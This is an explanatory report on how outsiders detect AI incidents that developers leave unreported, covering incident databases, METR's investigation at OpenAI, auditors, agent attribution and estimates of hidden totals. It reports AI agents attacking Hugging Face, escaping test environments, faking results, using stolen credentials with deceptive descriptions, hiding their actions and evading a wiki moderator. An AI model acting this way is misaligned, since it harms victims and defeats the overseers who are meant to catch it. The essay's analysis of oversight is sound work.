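Rewards do attract weak claims. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, more than half of them from two people, and made awards to 47. Staff have to review every tip. But a bad tip does little harm to the accused company if the agency dismisses it in private, and the larger share of settlements that Dey and colleagues found is hard to reconcile with a flood of baseless lawsuits. Whistleblower laws also require a reasonable belief, so they protect honest mistakes but not deliberate lies.

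AI companies have a better argument about leaks, since their staff know things that competitors would pay for and that criminals could use. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, which considers California's law too weak, accepts that legislators must balance disclosure against legitimate trade secrets. That balance depends mostly on who receives the information. An official bound by confidentiality can receive the details of a software flaw, while a victim usually needs to know only what happened to its systems and when. Since 2016, US law has also protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. This protection doesn't cover people who report a danger that is legal.

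Public disclosure is harder to justify but sometimes necessary. Gitau and colleagues would protect it only when reports to the company or the authorities have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. This is close to the European rule. Without such an exception, employees have nowhere safe to take a warning that a regulator ignores, as NHTSA overlooked the state trooper's report on the Cobalt.

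The last objection is that a company cannot work well if its staff are building cases against it. An engineer hoping for an award might let a problem grow instead of reporting it to a manager who could fix it. Existing award programmes try to prevent this. NHTSA generally refuses an award to an employee who skipped the company's internal channel, if that channel protects staff from retaliation. The SEC lets employees report internally first, and if they come to the SEC within 120 days, it treats their information as submitted on the date of the internal report.

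Internal reports also seem to be good for companies. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million reports to the internal hotlines of more than a thousand US companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. The hotlines may not have caused the difference, since staff at well-run companies may be more willing to speak up. Still, a high number of reports was not a sign of trouble, and a developer whose channel receives none should ask whether its employees trust the channel.

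## Can outsiders find what a company does not report?

Employees can lose their jobs for revealing a hidden incident. Outsiders usually risk less, but most of them can observe an incident only where it touched something outside the company, such as a server, a web page or a police inbox. Even so, outsiders exposed the German wiki and were the first to announce the break-in at Hugging Face. If employees keep quiet, the chance of exposure in the break-even model depends entirely on outsiders.

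### Victims, researchers and journalists

A victim's evidence can be as good as the developer's. On 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI published its full report, Hugging Face released a technical account with code and evidence from its own systems. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report was less technical and contained no code. Hugging Face's analysts had reconstructed roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

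Few victims are so well equipped to expose an incident. They have to notice it, recognise that an AI agent was responsible, and work out whose agent it was. Hugging Face and the wiki's moderator both got stuck at the last step, and the Philadelphia police had no obvious way to tell that a machine had written the tip they received. If a typical victim has an even chance at each step, only one incident in eight leads to the right developer.

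Researchers can search for incidents that no victim has reported, as Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd did when they found the wiki. They didn't need anyone's permission, since the agents had written on public pages. A search like theirs would miss an agent that had copied files from a private server. Such searches also tend to find the kinds of incidents people already know about. For example, the volunteers who followed Von Arx and Byrd mostly looked for other sites where agents had left messages.

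Journalists seldom detect an incident themselves. They publish what researchers and insiders tell them, and a published story can force a company to respond, as Reuters' story about the wiki did. A reporter can promise a source anonymity, but California's AI law does not protect employees who talk to the press. Reporters also can't demand a company's logs. Their readers care more about famous companies, so an escape at an obscure developer may never become a story.

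### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database collects these stories and holds well over a thousand incidents. Its editors decide which submissions count and which reports describe the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead uses software to scan news articles, group those about the same event, and sort the events into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could have.

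The OECD's monitor has recorded several hundred events a month, while the AI Incident Database added about 30 a month in 2025, by the Stanford AI Index's count. The gap comes from their methods. The OECD includes hazards, and its software can process far more articles than the database's few editors, though it is also more likely to list one event twice or include a story that only mentions AI.

Neither source can include an event that nobody has written about. Both also favour harms that make a good story and events in countries with a large press, especially an English-language one. According to McGregor, the *Guardian* relied on the AI Incident Database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an industrial scale. The database can track that trend because fraud victims complain to banks, police and reporters. It couldn't have recorded agents escaping from closed tests in May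 2026, because nobody outside OpenAI knew about the escapes.

McGregor hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own incidents, but eight years after he started, they have not. He thinks governments hold back partly because a register of harms makes powerful companies easier to sue, so it is politically harder to set up than a collection of data on security flaws. He therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of incident and open a path to federal reporting.

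### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A small team of outsiders exposed a deception that official tests had missed for years. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit that expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The work cost less than $100,000. The researchers put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads, taking one car between Los Angeles and Seattle.

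In road tests, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on most routes, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had passed in a California state laboratory because Volkswagen's software recognised the conditions of a laboratory test and ran the pollution controls fully only then.

The researchers published their results in May 2014. They did not accuse Volkswagen of cheating, because they did not know why the road and laboratory results differed. When regulators asked, the company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and offered a software update that did not fix the problem. In September 2015, after regulators had threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models, it admitted using software to cheat the laboratory tests. Volkswagen had installed that software in about 11 million cars worldwide, and in 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3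 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

Several conditions made this possible. Volkswagen sold the cars to anyone, so the researchers could rent or borrow them without asking the company. They had their own instruments and a legal limit to compare the readings with. Cars of the same model ran the same software, so the researchers could learn a good deal about thousands of cars by testing one. Regulators could also block sales, and without that threat Volkswagen might have kept blaming road conditions.

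Researchers can do something similar with a public AI model by buying an account and asking it thousands of questions. However, the developer can read the questions, change the model overnight or close the account. Outsiders cannot test a model this way if the company uses it only internally. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release.

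### Evaluators and government institutes

Outsiders can examine a company's internal models only with its permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a large amount of unpublished information for a report published in May 2026. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some had escaped from test environments, invented results or tried to hide what they had done. Outsiders had found far fewer incidents on the open web. But all four companies took part voluntarily, and a company with something to hide could have declined.

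The US government also relies on companies' consent. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation review their models before release, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Claims Journal (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the purpose as understanding a model's security implications before it reaches the market. A reviewer with that task has little reason to ask what earlier models did during training, and an incident may happen months before a finished model is available to review.

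The public also cannot check how thorough such reviews are. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting frontier models and was sharing it only with companies that might take part.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at a single AI incident so far. On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents, and the next day it agreed terms with OpenAI. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, did the work. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because the company invited them back twice.

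They were to answer seven questions about the agents between 26 June and 13 July: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the May message board and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs.

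The terms gave METR part of the access it had proposed.

| What METR had proposed | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not the main model |
| Read complete records of the agents' work | About 1,300 records, most of which OpenAI supplied on the third visit |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
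| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said it had shut down and encrypted the main model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it also prevented outsiders from checking how the model behaved under other conditions.

Critics have objected that the team was too small, that its scope was too narrow, and that a company with power over the text should not call the result independent. OpenAI could remove any unpublished information from the text, and it let the team print only thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the team's private report to the company had contained more than a hundred. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI, and it needs the company's consent to investigate the next incident.

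METR wrote that it wanted to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and it wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to them except where the report indicates otherwise. There is no evidence that METR softened a finding, but readers can't see what it left out.

Another objection is that the team used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. Most of the records ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. At an average of two million tokens each, 1,300 records would come to about two billion words, which would take one person about 65 working years to read. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials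 to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying but was not confident it would have noticed a lie.

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) points out that OpenAI's own report did not give the number of agents involved. METR investigated and counted about 700, a figure OpenAI accepted. METR also corrected the company's account of the agents' motive and found that about 7% of the records contained faked actions, all in small experiments.

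The longer stay made the findings more accurate. On the first two visits the team had about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team mistook "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, for a stage of a project. It learned only on the third visit that this was the name of an agent, which had coordinated much of the cheating. If METR had left after the two planned days, it would probably have published that mistake.

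METR's arrangement with OpenAI was therefore good for learning about agents, but it was not meant to show whether a company reports honestly. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the law firm that Cruise and GM hired interviewed 88 people and read the staff's internal messages. METR, by contrast, spoke to nine researchers, mostly about what the agents had done, and had no mandate to ask who had known what in May. It did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims. The advisers asked to validate OpenAI's key findings, including the security company CrowdStrike, were working for OpenAI.

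### Auditors by 31 December

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have each promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the same date they will form internal teams to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. They have until 31 January to put minimum standards for those controls in place, and aim to have a board committee review compliance by then.

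These commitments do not specify what the auditor may see, to whom it reports or whether it may publish anything. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to confirm that its new safety team exists. Stan notes that the companies have not set a date for the auditors to finish either. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to companies to police themselves.

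Older industries have written terms for how audits are paid for and reported. After Honda failed to report claims, NHTSA required it to pay for two audits and publish them. Hyundai's auditor reported directly to the agency. Under US law, if the auditor of a listed company finds a serious illegal act and management does nothing, the auditor must tell the board. The board then has one business day to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission, and if it does not, the auditor must.

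Such duties don't ensure that auditors will uncover what a company conceals. Auditors exposed only 10% of the corporate frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied, even though financial auditors have the right to see a company's books. An AI auditor would do better to check a sample of agent runs for incidents missing from the developer's register than to review policies. It would need access to the raw logs of internal tests and permission to publish at least the percentage of incidents missing from the register, which would reveal no trade secrets.

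### Protection for researchers

AI companies' terms of service usually forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, so many people who test public models break those terms. US law also makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this does not stop companies from suing. The policy also focuses on security flaws, so it may not cover a researcher who gets a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice. In 2024 US copyright officials declined to exempt such research from the ban on bypassing technical locks.

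That year, more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue people who did safety research in good faith and disclosed their findings responsibly, and not to close their accounts. Companies worry, reasonably, that a criminal caught probing a model would claim to be a researcher. To limit this problem, the protection could require researchers to register beforehand, tell the company first, and leave other people's data alone. Someone outside the company should decide who qualifies, since the company has an interest in excluding its critics.

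People who search the web for stray agents also need legal protection. Agents have left messages about access keys that belong to other people, and a researcher who tries a key to confirm that it works may be committing a crime. Telling the key's owner is safer. The law should at least make clear that researchers may read and copy what agents have posted in public.

None of this would give outsiders access to models that are never released. For those models, the protection has to cover invited testers, who currently depend on the developer for both access and permission to publish.

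### Tracing an agent to its developer

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that the names agents used on the wiki pointed to OpenAI, as did traffic in the server logs from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither clue is proof, because anyone can type a name and many companies rent computers from Microsoft. Visits to the wiki from OpenAI's own office network were better evidence.

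To make attribution more reliable, GovAI proposes replacing such clues with a label that is hard to fake. The label could be a digital signature. The developer publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. Its network uses the secret key to sign every request an agent sends to a website, and the site checks the signature against the published key. OpenAI's public ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests this way. If the agents on the German wiki had done so, the moderator could have learned whose they were on the first day.

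An escaped agent can still avoid the label. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had set up a staging ground on Modal, a cloud computing service, and requests sent from there would have carried no signature. Agents can also adapt. When one agent on the wiki noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup page with a name starting with "ZZZ".

When an agent is not caught, developers could instead answer enquiries from victims. A victim would send the address and time of a suspicious visit, and the developer would have to check its logs for any agent that had used the machine at that address. The victim would still depend on the developer's honesty, but a false answer would leave a dated written record.

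### Estimating the hidden total

Outsiders can use the overlap between two incomplete lists of incidents to estimate roughly how many incidents are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose a company reports 40 incidents in a year, outsiders find 20, and 8 appear on both lists. The company therefore reported 8 of the 20 incidents that outsiders found, or 40%. If it also reported 40% of all its incidents, then its 40 reports are 40% of the total:

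40 × 20 / 8 = 100

The two lists together contain 40 + 20 − 8 = 52 different incidents, so about 48 of the estimated 100 are on neither list. The estimate is rough because the overlap is small. By chance, the overlap could easily have been 5 or 11, which would have put the estimated total at 160 or 73.

The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other incident to be on the second list. This is rarely true of AI incidents. An agent that defaces a public website is easy for outsiders to find and hard for a company to deny, while an agent that reads a file it shouldn't is easy for both to miss. The next table divides a company's incidents into these two kinds, with figures that produce the same lists as before.

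| Kind of incident | Actual number | Company reports | Outsiders find | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Quiet | 200 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 250 | 40 | 20 | 8 |

The formula still gives 100, but the true total is 250. Outsiders found only conspicuous incidents, which the company was four times as likely to report as inconspicuous ones. The overlap therefore makes the company look more candid than it is, and the estimate is too low. The same happens when a company confirms an incident because outsiders have already found it, as OpenAI did with the wiki.

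The estimate can also come out too high if researchers ignore incidents that a company has already announced, because the two lists then overlap less. An investigator can reduce both errors by estimating each kind of incident separately, or by adding a third list, such as whistleblowers' reports, to test whether the first two are linked. Neither method helps with a kind of incident that never appears on the outsiders' list.

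METR made a similar comparison inside OpenAI. It picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched its records for the action that posted each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its records had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The check worked because the board and the records were separate traces of the same agents.

California's reporting portal could collect both lists for AI incidents, but the state's reporting threshold is so high that the developers' list may be empty. If no incident appears on both lists, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.
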